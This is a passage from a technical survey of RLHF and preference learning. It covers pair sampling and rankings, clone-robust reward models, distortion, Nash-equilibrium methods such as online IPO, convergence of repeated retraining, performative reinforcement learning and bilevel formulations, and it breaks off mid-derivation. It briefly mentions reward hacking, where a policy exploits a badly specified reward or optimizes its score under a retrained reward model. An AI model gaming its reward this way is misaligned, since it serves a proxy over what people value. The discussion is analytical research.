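When people disagree, a single reward is misleading even without a loop, but the choice of pairs can't always change the ranking. Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on win rates without the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the choice of pairs cannot reverse the order if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that if people on balance prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. The result carries over to reward models with free scores because they and IPO both rank outputs by average win rate.

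The population in which half the labelers are indifferent meets this condition, with rates of 73%, 73% and 75%, so the choice of pairs affects only the sizes of the gaps. The 60/40 population fails it, because everyone prefers B to C but only 60% prefer A to C. Chen and colleagues show that for any number of outputs above two, there are preferences with a clear majority order under which the best output can be ranked anywhere except last, depending on the sampling.

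If engineers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, A wins both of its comparisons in the 60/40 example and ranks first whichever pairs people label. However, a 60% majority then counts the same as a unanimous vote.

A Bradley-Terry model can rank policies in the wrong order when their quality varies, even if everyone agrees on what counts as success. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their test results, gives an example in which one policy completes a whole task 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while another always completes 80% or 90% of it. The second policy has the higher average, but the first wins about 70% of their comparisons, so the model ranks the first one higher. More data increases confidence in that ranking instead of correcting it.

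Real reward models do not give each output a free score, because they have to generalize to new ones. This adds another kind of error. With free scores, an output that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can fail when the reward is linear in fixed features. The same parameters must fit every comparison, so frequent pairs, or pairs with large feature differences, can outweigh a unanimous verdict. (A linear reward also cannot represent a preference that peaks at a middle value.)

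### Near-duplicate outputs

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, and each wording can act as a separate opponent. Suppose, for the same 60/40 population, that the candidates are three wordings of A, three of B and one of C, all equally common. C makes up 14% of the candidates, and A comes first. A second wording of C introduces no new answer, but it raises C's share to 25% and puts B first.

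In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate response barely changes the learned rewards. Standard reward modelling does not have this property. They propose weighting each candidate response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other candidate, and weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Two nearly identical responses then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone.

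The guarantee assumes that similar outputs get similar judgements, and it depends on a measure of distance between texts. Halpern and colleagues point out that engineers still have to decide when two responses count as close. The weights also cannot restore an output that the policy has stopped producing. If no wording of C remains, its part of the space goes to the nearest candidates.

### How much average utility can be lost?

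Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when a method combines different people's preferences. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(z)))$. A larger $\kappa$ makes choices follow utilities more closely. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons.

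If each person labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

A small group with a strong preference and a large group with a weak opposite one can produce an even split, and the labels don't show which group has more at stake. If people choose the best possible output over the worst one 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D(\kappa)$ is 2.34.

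For RLHF without a KL penalty, the distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, or 5.5 in this case. With a limit on KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, because the pairs may come from a very different distribution than the outputs the policy can choose.

Their proof uses three outputs, here called D, E and F, and works with numbers like these at $\kappa=4.6$:

| Output | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility | Share of sampled outputs | Win rate against F |
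|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 99% | 50% |

Nearly all comparisons involve F, and E does slightly better against F than D does, so the reward model scores E above D, even though people prefer D 70% of the time when they compare the two directly. This mistake would be harmless if the policy could produce F. But if the reference policy almost never produces F, the KL limit keeps it rare, leaving the policy with D and E. The policy then moves towards E, which has about a fifth of D's average utility.

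Collecting new comparisons from the policy would help here, because labelers would compare D with E directly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference policy, so the exponential result doesn't show how iterated RLHF performs.

They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of $\kappa$, if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently. Algorithms that select the most informative pairs and leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena both break this independence. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The result covers the worst case, and neither example shows how large the loss is in practice.

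### Replacing the reward with an equilibrium between policies

One response is to stop looking for a single reward. No ranking agrees with every majority in the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The alternative is to treat alignment as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the output that people prefer. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a person prefers an output from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The first policy's payoff is

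$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the second policy tries to minimize it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither can improve its result by changing alone. This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both policies are the same. With the cycle above and a reference policy that produces all three outputs equally often, the equilibrium policy does so too, and every output wins half of its comparisons against it.

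Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that learning from one's own samples can lead to this equilibrium. They start from IPO. For a single prompt, let $h(y)=\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The IPO loss is the average of

$$\Big(h(y^+) - h(y^-) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

over labelled pairs. If people prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability $p$, the target for $h(y)-h(z)$ is $+1/(2\beta)$ with probability $p$ and $-1/(2\beta)$ otherwise, which averages to $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. When all pairs come from a fixed distribution $\mu$, the best policy satisfies

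$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(p(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big),$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against outputs from $\mu$. The result still depends on the source of the opponents, much like a reward model's ranking.

Online IPO draws both outputs from the current policy. Each gradient step treats the data as fixed, ignoring the policy's effect on future pairs. Training can stop only at a policy that satisfies the same equation with $\pi$ itself in place of $\mu$. This policy is the equilibrium, called a stable point in performative prediction.

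In the 60/40 example, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium policy produces A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. This policy is far more balanced than the RLHF policies at the same $\beta$, partly because win rates can differ by at most 1, whereas rewards can differ by any amount.

Even a small change in how pairs are sampled changes what training converges to. Calandriello and colleagues also studied a variant that draws its pairs from a mixture of the current and reference policies, with weight $m$ on the reference policy. When training converges, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a KL weight of $\beta/(1-m)$. At $m=0.125$, that weight is about 14% larger than $\beta$.

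The definition of the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ implies that, for any rival policy $\pi'$,

$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

So no rival that stays as close to the reference policy can win more than half the time. A rival that moves further away may win more often, but its advantage cannot exceed $\beta$ times the extra divergence. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, this approach also achieves the lowest possible distortion, $D(\kappa)$, under any sampling method that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

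None of this protects minorities. In the 60/40 example, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the equilibrium policy produces only A, which 40% of people like least. B might have the higher average utility, but we cannot tell from the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can also affect the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, although exact copies do not.

The equilibrium also differs from the RLHF solution when a true reward exists. Suppose there are only two outputs, the reference policy produces both equally often, and people prefer the better one 70% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF with the true reward produces the better one about 4,800 times as often as the other, while the equilibrium policy produces it 7.4 times as often. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO can settle at the RLHF solution under the Bradley-Terry model, so whether training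 reaches the equilibrium depends on the loss as well as on drawing pairs from the current policy.

They compared the methods on summarizing news articles, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. Online IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons with online DPO's and 79% with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. The second figure may overstate online IPO's advantage, because they chose its settings by how well it did against that policy. The experiment covered one task and a fairly small model of 770 million parameters, and it did not test whether preferences were cyclic.

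The labels for online IPO came from a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, but it can still be misspecified or poorly trained on the policy's current outputs. The regret bound that Wu and colleagues proved for general preferences assumes no misspecification. If that assumption fails, the best-fitting model again depends on which pairs are labeled, and training aims at the equilibrium of a game defined by the model's predictions rather than people's preferences.

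## When does repeated retraining settle down?

A misspecified reward model learns different scores from different pairs, and each new set of scores changes the policy that supplies the next pairs. Over many rounds, the policy may converge, oscillate, or diverge. Roughly, it converges when a new reward model changes the data only a little compared with how firmly the data determine the fit. A small KL weight makes convergence harder. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds together often helps.

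### A condition that guarantees convergence

Perdomo and colleagues study *repeated risk minimization*, in which each new model minimizes the loss on the data that the previous model induced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_\theta\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)).$$

Their theorem uses three constants. The first is the *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ of the distribution map, which satisfies

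$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for every pair of models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when either the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity* $\alpha$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward: a model at distance $s$ from the best one has a loss at least $\alpha s^2/2$ higher.

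The theorem states that

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{\alpha}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon L/\alpha$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most this ratio. Getting a hundred times closer takes at most 7 rounds if the ratio is 0.5 and at most 44 if it is 0.9.

To prove this, we compare two models at distance $s$ from each other. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon s$, so at any given parameters the average gradients differ by at most $L\varepsilon s$. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\alpha$ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the two minima are at most $L\varepsilon s/\alpha$ apart. With the biased coin from earlier, for example, each refit cuts the distance to the stable forecast to a fifth of what it was.

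With limited data, retraining only gets close to the stable model. The theorem for this case requires the ratio to be below one half, and the number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### What goes wrong without the condition

Perdomo and colleagues drop one assumption at a time to show that each matters. In their three examples, $\theta$ is a single number and the outcome $y$ depends only on $\theta$.

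| Assumption dropped | Loss | Outcome | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 | $y=\varepsilon\theta$ | Alternates between 1 and −1, however small $\varepsilon$ is |
| Smoothness | $C\max(-1,y\theta)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, with $C$ large | $y=\varepsilon\theta$ | Alternates between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$ |
| Ratio below 1 | $(y-\theta)^2$ | $y=1+\varepsilon\theta$, with $\varepsilon\ge1$ | Runs off to infinity |

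In the last example with $\varepsilon=2$, the only stable model is $\theta=-1$, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The first example differs more sharply from ordinary learning, where a convex loss is enough to find the best model and strong convexity only speeds up the search.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. The researchers also tested a version of retraining that takes a single gradient step between deployments. None of their settings met the theoretical condition for this version. It converged anyway when applicants responded weakly, but diverged when they responded strongly.

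A second theorem limits how far apart the two kinds of solution can be. For every performatively stable model and every performatively optimal one,

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\alpha},$$

where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss itself changes with the data. In the coin example, if the forecast must be a valid probability, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. For a reward model, this closeness is of limited value, because the performative optimum can itself lead to a poor policy.

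### Does RLHF meet the condition?

If some reward model matches people's choices exactly and the policy gives every output a nonzero probability, retraining with unlimited labels and no regularizer finds the true reward in one round and stays there. Convergence problems therefore come from misspecified reward models, regularization, limited labels, or outputs that labelers never see.

Wolf and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies in these harder cases. They point out that a small change in the reward model can change the optimal policy a great deal, so the distribution map generally lacks the required sensitivity bound. This is certainly right without a KL penalty, because when two outputs have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the reward model can move all of the policy's probability from one to the other.

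A KL penalty does give a bound, which follows from the exact solution for the policy. Suppose two reward models differ by at most $\eta$ on every output. As the scores move gradually from the first model to the second, the logarithm of each output's probability changes by $1/\beta$ times the change in its own score relative to the average change. Adding this up shows that at most a share $\eta/(2\beta)$ of the policy's probability moves between outputs. For pairs of independent outputs, the limit is $\eta/\beta$. The label law is fixed, so the labels add nothing. If the reward is linear in features and no feature vector is longer than 1, then $\eta$ is at most the distance between the parameters, and

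$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\phi),\mathcal{D}(\phi')\big) \le \frac{D}{\beta}\,\|\phi-\phi'\|,$$

where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two labelled comparisons.

So the sensitivity is at most a constant times $1/\beta$, which can still be very large. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta=0.0001$ in their experiments, so their doubt is reasonable in practice even though a finite bound exists. The bound also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. A policy whose training stops early may be less sensitive.

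Strong convexity is the other difficulty. With linear rewards, the curvature of the expected loss is the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(\phi^\top z)\,zz^\top\big],$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two outputs' features and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. A pair of identical outputs has $z=0$ and contributes nothing, so the curvature weakens as the policy's outputs grow alike. Suppose there are two outputs, equally common under the reference policy, whose rewards differ by 1. At $\beta=1$, 39% of pairs contain both outputs. At $\beta=0.1$, only 0.009% do, and the curvature is about 4,300 times smaller.

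Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the sensitivity bound tenfold and cuts the curvature 4,300-fold, which makes the theorem's ratio about 43,000 times worse. Near a given reward model, the ratio grows only like $1/\beta$, because a policy that nearly always produces the same output also barely changes when the scores change slightly, and this lower sensitivity largely offsets the lower curvature. The theorem's ratio grows faster because it combines the highest sensitivity across all reward models with the lowest curvature, and these can occur at very different reward models.

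Regularization can restore strong convexity, but it limits how far training can move the policy from the reference policy. If engineers add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi\|^2$ to the loss, and feature vectors are again no longer than 1, the average gradient changes by at most $4/\beta$ times the change in $\phi$. Any $\lambda$ above $4/\beta$ therefore guarantees convergence. But a penalty that strong also keeps the fitted $\phi$ shorter than $\beta/2$, so the trained policy cannot change the reference policy's relative odds of two outputs by more than a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. The constants are crude and a weaker penalty might be enough, but a penalty this strong would prevent most of the changes RLHF is meant to make.

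Retraining can also settle at settings far outside the guaranteed range. In the earlier 60/40 example at $\beta=0.1$, the lead passes from B to A between the first two policies. With unlimited labels, further retraining on the latest pairs causes no more reversals and converges to a policy that produces A about 97% of the time.

### A linear reward for a curved preference

A one-dimensional example shows when repeated retraining settles down and when it doesn't. Let each output be a number $y$ with true utility $-(y-1)^2$, so people prefer outputs closer to 1. The reward model is misspecified because it can only learn a straight line, $r(y)=wy$. The reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

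In each round, engineers compare two outputs, one unit above and one unit below the policy's current mean $m$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they observe the difference in utility directly:

$$-(m+1-1)^2 + (m-1-1)^2 = 4-4m.$$

The reward model assigns these outputs a difference of $2w$, so least squares gives $w=2-2m$. This is the slope of the true utility at $m$. (Random pairs from the policy would give the same slope on average.) Training on a linear reward shifts the reference distribution by $w/\beta$ without changing its variance, so the new mean is

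$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{2-2m}{\beta}.$$

Retraining leaves the mean unchanged only at $m=2/(2+\beta)$. The best policy for the true utility under the KL penalty has the same mean, so the stable point is as good as a linear reward allows. That policy has a smaller variance, which no linear reward can produce.

| Round | $\beta=4$, latest data | $\beta=1$, latest data | $\beta=1$, all data pooled |
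|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | −10 | 0.667 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Each round halves the distance to the optimum at $\beta=4$ but doubles it at $\beta=1$, where the policy's average utility falls from −2 to −122 by round 4. Each fitted slope is correct for the outputs on which engineers measured it, but retraining moves the policy along that slope far beyond those outputs.

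The theorem's constants can be calculated for this example. The squared loss $(2w-u)^2$, where $u$ is the observed difference in utility, has curvature 8, and its gradient changes by 4 per unit of $u$. The proof uses only the gradient's rate of change with the data, so $L=4$. Changing $w$ by 1 moves the mean by $1/\beta$ and $u$ by $4/\beta$. The ratio is therefore $4\times(4/\beta)/8 = 2/\beta$, which is below 1 when $\beta$ exceeds 2. At $\beta=2$, the mean alternates between 0 and 1.

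Smaller steps would solve the problem in this case. At $\beta=1$, if training moved the mean only a third of the way from its current value to the new one, the mean would reach 0.667 in the first round. Stopping policy training early may have a similar effect in practice. Smaller steps help here because the loop overshoots, so a mean that is too high makes the next one too low. They would only slow the divergence in the runaway example with $y=1+2\theta$, where a value of $\theta$ that is too high makes the next one higher still.

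### Why pooling helps

In the last column of the table, engineers fit each reward model to the data from all rounds so far. The pairs always have the same spacing, so the fitted slope is $2-2\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average of all past means. After $n$ rounds, a new mean moves this average by only $1/(n+1)$ of the distance between the two, so pooling the data acts like taking smaller and smaller steps.

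If the policies converge under pooling, old data make up a vanishing share of the total, and the limit is a policy that would also stay unchanged if retrained only on its own data. In this example, pooling converges for any positive $\beta$, but the mean can swing widely in early rounds. At $\beta=0.1$, the first means are 0, 20, −180 and about 1,087. In exact arithmetic, the mean swings as far as about −176,000 before reaching the optimum after 21 rounds of data. Real outputs cannot vary this much, but the calculation shows that intermediate policies can be unsafe to use even when retraining eventually converges.

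Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a general result about methods of this kind in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. In their setting, a learner picks a model $\theta_t$ in each round, sees a data point $z_t$ drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, and incurs the loss $\ell(z_t;\theta_t)$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every possible sequence of losses.

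The theorem states that the models from any deterministic no-regret algorithm satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{Risk}(\theta_t,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{Risk}(\theta',\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)) + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

on average over the random data, as long as the loss is bounded. It makes no assumption about the distribution map, which may be highly sensitive or even discontinuous. The proof uses the same fact that keeps labels fair: the learner fixes $\theta_t$ before nature draws $z_t$. The differences between observed and expected losses then form a martingale difference sequence and average zero.

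The stable object here is a mixture that picks one of the $T$ models at random for each prediction. It is stable because no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Randomizing avoids the need for a single stable model, which may not exist. Even when one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if the ratio $\varepsilon L/\alpha$ is well above 1, according to a 2026 proof that Farina and Perdomo cite.

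Pooling is the algorithm known as *follow the leader*, which is no-regret when every loss is $\alpha$-strongly convex. After $T$ rounds, the gap from exact stability is then at most $G^2(1+\ln T)/(2\alpha T)$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. If $G^2/(2\alpha)=1$, the bound is about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

In the earlier example, retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Pooling instead gives forecasts of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and so on, which approach ½.

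This result requires a strongly convex loss, and the Bradley-Terry loss on a single comparison is not strongly convex because the comparison only gives information about the reward difference between two outputs, not about other directions in parameter space. Engineers could add a regularizer to get the guarantee for pooling. Farina and Perdomo also cover gradient descent, which needs only convexity but has a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their second-order method works with the unregularized log loss and has a gap of order $d\log T/T$ for $d$ parameters. None of these guarantees extends to a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters.

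Another version of the theorem allows each round's data to depend on every earlier model. This covers RLHF projects that continue training the previous policy instead of restarting from the reference policy.

### Stable on average, but still cycling

Models can keep changing and still be stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense. In the earlier cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the reference policy produces all three equally often. Equal scores and an even policy are stable. Suppose label noise slightly upsets this balance and engineers refit to unlimited new pairs each round. In a linear approximation, the imbalance changes by a factor of about $0.46/\beta$ per round, so it fades at $\beta=1$ but grows more than fourfold per round at $\beta=0.1$.

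At $\beta=0.1$, retraining never settles down once the policy mostly produces B. Labelers prefer A to B, so the next policy mostly produces A. They prefer C to A, so the one after that mostly produces C, and then the policy goes back to mostly producing B.

These three reward models are nonetheless stable as a mixture. When the policy mostly produces A, its second most common output is B, which is about 4,800 times rarer. The current reward model correctly predicts that A beats B 70% of the time. It is badly wrong about A against C, but that pair almost never comes up. The same is true at the other two points in the cycle. A single reward model fitted to data from the whole cycle does best by giving every answer the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. No fixed reward model therefore has a lower average loss than the mixture, even though users would see the policy's most common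 answer change every round.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that a mixture is good, and Farina and Perdomo leave open when stability and optimality coincide. In RLHF, using the mixture literally would mean drawing at random from past reward models, including the poor ones from early rounds, and answering with the policy trained on the one drawn.

### A forerunner in imitation learning

Robotics researchers encountered a similar loop before RLHF. In imitation learning, a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations, such as a person steering a car. When the policy makes a small mistake, it can end up in a situation the demonstrations don't cover and make further mistakes there. Over a task of $T$ steps, the total loss from these errors can grow like $T^2$.

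In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. The current policy acts, the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the correct action, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues analysed this as a follow-the-leader algorithm and proved that at least one policy in the sequence performs well in the situations it brings about itself. Under suitable conditions, its total cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, $T$.

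DAgger has the same structure as pooled RLHF, with the expert in place of the labelers. But the expert's answers train the policy directly, whereas the labelers' answers train a reward model that the policy is then optimized against. An accurate fit on the current policy's outputs is therefore less reassuring in RLHF, because optimization will push the next policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

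### When the policy changes the task

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies when policies settle if deploying them changes the actual rewards. The policy acts over many steps, moving between states and collecting rewards. Both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy in use. A recommender system, for example, may change its users' habits. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it.

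A stable policy can be worse than an unstable one even in a problem with a single state. Suppose a policy picks action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and $b$ otherwise, and the rewards are $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Whenever $\theta$ is positive, $b$ has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always picks $b$ and gets a reward of ½ per step. A policy that picks $a$ a quarter of the time gets an average of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because picking $a$ occasionally raises the reward for $b$.

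Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimization converges if the learner adds a strong enough quadratic penalty on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With $S$ states and a discount factor $\gamma$, the weight on future rewards, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities. For ten states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon_r=0.01$ and fixed transitions, this is about 76,000, although the rewards in such a problem might total no more than 10. The penalty would swamp them.

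The experiments by Mandal and colleagues were more encouraging. A learner steered a character through a grid while other agents could overrule its moves. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a penalty of only 1, repeated optimization settled when the other agents' behaviour changed smoothly with the learner's policy, but not when they reacted sharply. A stronger penalty made convergence more likely and faster. Mandal and colleagues show that, with a suitable penalty, the stable policy's shortfall from the performative optimum shrinks to zero as the sensitivities approach zero.

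Extensions published in 2024 and 2025 to cases such as corrupted data and gradually adjusting environments also aimed only at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first algorithm that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares their values in the environments they induce, and uses the differences to estimate how to change the policy. The proof requires that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, that every state keeps a minimum probability of being visited, and that the regularizer is strong enough to dominate the environment's response.

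The result about mixtures does not fully carry over. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) constructs a problem in which no mixture of policies is stable in the usual sense. A simple case has two rooms with two doors each. The same door is safe in both rooms, and choosing the other ends the attempt. After each deployment, the safe door becomes whichever one gives the deployed policy the lower chance of getting through both rooms.

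No policy can then get through more than a quarter of the time. But across any mixture, one door is safe at least half of the time, so a fixed policy that always picks that door would have succeeded at least that often in the same environments, which means the mixture can always be improved on. With only one room, this difficulty disappears, because a policy that tosses a fair coin gets through half of the time.

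In prediction, a rival model would be evaluated on the same data as the deployed one, but a rival policy reaches different states. Mandal therefore defines a weaker property, *local* stability, which weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policy reaches each state. For any environment map, a simple algorithm achieves local stability on average over its policies, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

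Ordinary RLHF resembles the one-room case, since people compare complete outputs and the policy does not change the true reward. The fitted reward model does change with the policy, so one can apply this framework by treating that model as the environment. A policy is then stable if it is optimal for the reward model fitted to its own comparisons. In the linear example, the fitted slope changes by 2 for each unit change in the policy's mean, and retraining converges when the KL weight exceeds 2, so the regularization must again be stronger than the environment's response to the policy.

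The two-room problem doesn't arise when text is generated token by token either, because adding a token has the same effect on the text whichever policy is in use. Only the rewards vary with the policy. For this case, Mandal's bounds imply that a mixture of policies can get arbitrarily close to full stability, however abruptly the rewards respond. However, the algorithm updates each state separately, and it can't do that for every partial text a language model might write. The guarantee also concerns the fitted rewards, so a stable mixture can still perform badly under the true reward.

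## Should the policy take account of its effect on the reward model?

In ordinary iterated RLHF, engineers fit the reward model without accounting for how its scores influence the data, then train the policy without accounting for how its outputs influence the next reward model. Either step could include the missing effect in its gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. Including the policy's effect on the next reward model can prevent some failures of retraining, but it trains the policy to maximize its score under a retrained reward model, which may differ from what people value.

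Both corrections are forms of *bilevel optimization*, in which one optimization problem contains the solution of another. Game theorists call this structure a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice after anticipating the follower's best response. In RLHF, this anticipation is only an extra term in a formula, so the policy does not need to plan.

### When the reward model leads

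Chakraborty and colleagues make the reward model the leader. As described earlier, they look for the reward model that best predicts labels on pairs from its own optimal policy. Let $P_\phi(c)$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the label $c$, and $q_\phi$ the pair distribution of the policy trained on $r_\phi$. The gradient of their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(c)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

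Ordinary reward modelling uses only the first average. The second changes the reward model so that its policy produces pairs with more predictable labels.

To calculate the second average, engineers need to know how the optimal policy changes with $\phi$. In general, this means inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, estimate that even a three-layer network for a robotics task would require a Hessian for about a million parameters. Such a matrix has about a trillion entries.

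*REBEL* avoids the Hessian by using a penalty in place of the requirement that the policy be optimal. After a further simplification, the reward model is trained to maximize the likelihood of the labels minus a multiple of the value it assigns to its own best policy. Subtracting this value discourages optimistic scores, which may prevent overrating but could also make it harder to discover underrated outputs. The exploration bonuses in XPO and VPO add a similar value instead.

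Other work tries to make the bilevel problem tractable. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, develop penalty methods for a wider class of such problems. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, note that many earlier solutions assume a separate probability for every output, which a neural network doesn't have. Their method needs only first derivatives, and the number of samples grows like $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many samples, compared with 100 times at the usual $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate.

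Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, use the exact solution for the KL-penalized policy to write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. This turns the two problems into one, and the gradient is the usual DPO term plus a term for the policy's effect on which pairs appear.

Ding and colleagues argue that the extra term encourages exploration because it favours pairs of very different outputs. It does discourage identical outputs, but it most favours pairs with a predictable winner. SAIL therefore has the same weakness as the log loss described earlier, which is that a policy can lower the loss by producing a poor output alongside a good one.

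After ordinary DPO, the Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters won 39.1% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. It won 50.4% after training with a version of SAIL in which it generated some of the responses and labelled them with its own implicit reward, and 47.2% when a separate reward model labelled them instead. Ordinary DPO used only the fixed dataset, so these gains combine the effects of fresh responses and the extra gradient term. In tests on a smaller model, the self-labelling version became unstable when the extra term's weight exceeded 0.4.

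Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the average squared gradient of their objective shrinks like $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. The proof assumes a unique optimal policy for each reward model and exact values for the derivatives. It guarantees progress towards a point where the gradient is zero, which may not give the best reward model.

### When the policy leads

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the reverse order in STA-RLHF, a 2024 method in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. Gauthier and colleagues adopt this order and call it the natural one. The order is not settled, because *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer of the reward model as the leader and reward hacking as the follower exploiting a badly specified reward. In a repeating loop, each side acts before the other, so the order only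 determines which side's indirect effects the gradient includes.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters of the reward model after fitting to that policy's data. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the policy's KL-penalized objective under the reward model $r_\phi$. A leading policy maximizes $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, its value under the reward model that its own data produce. By the chain rule,

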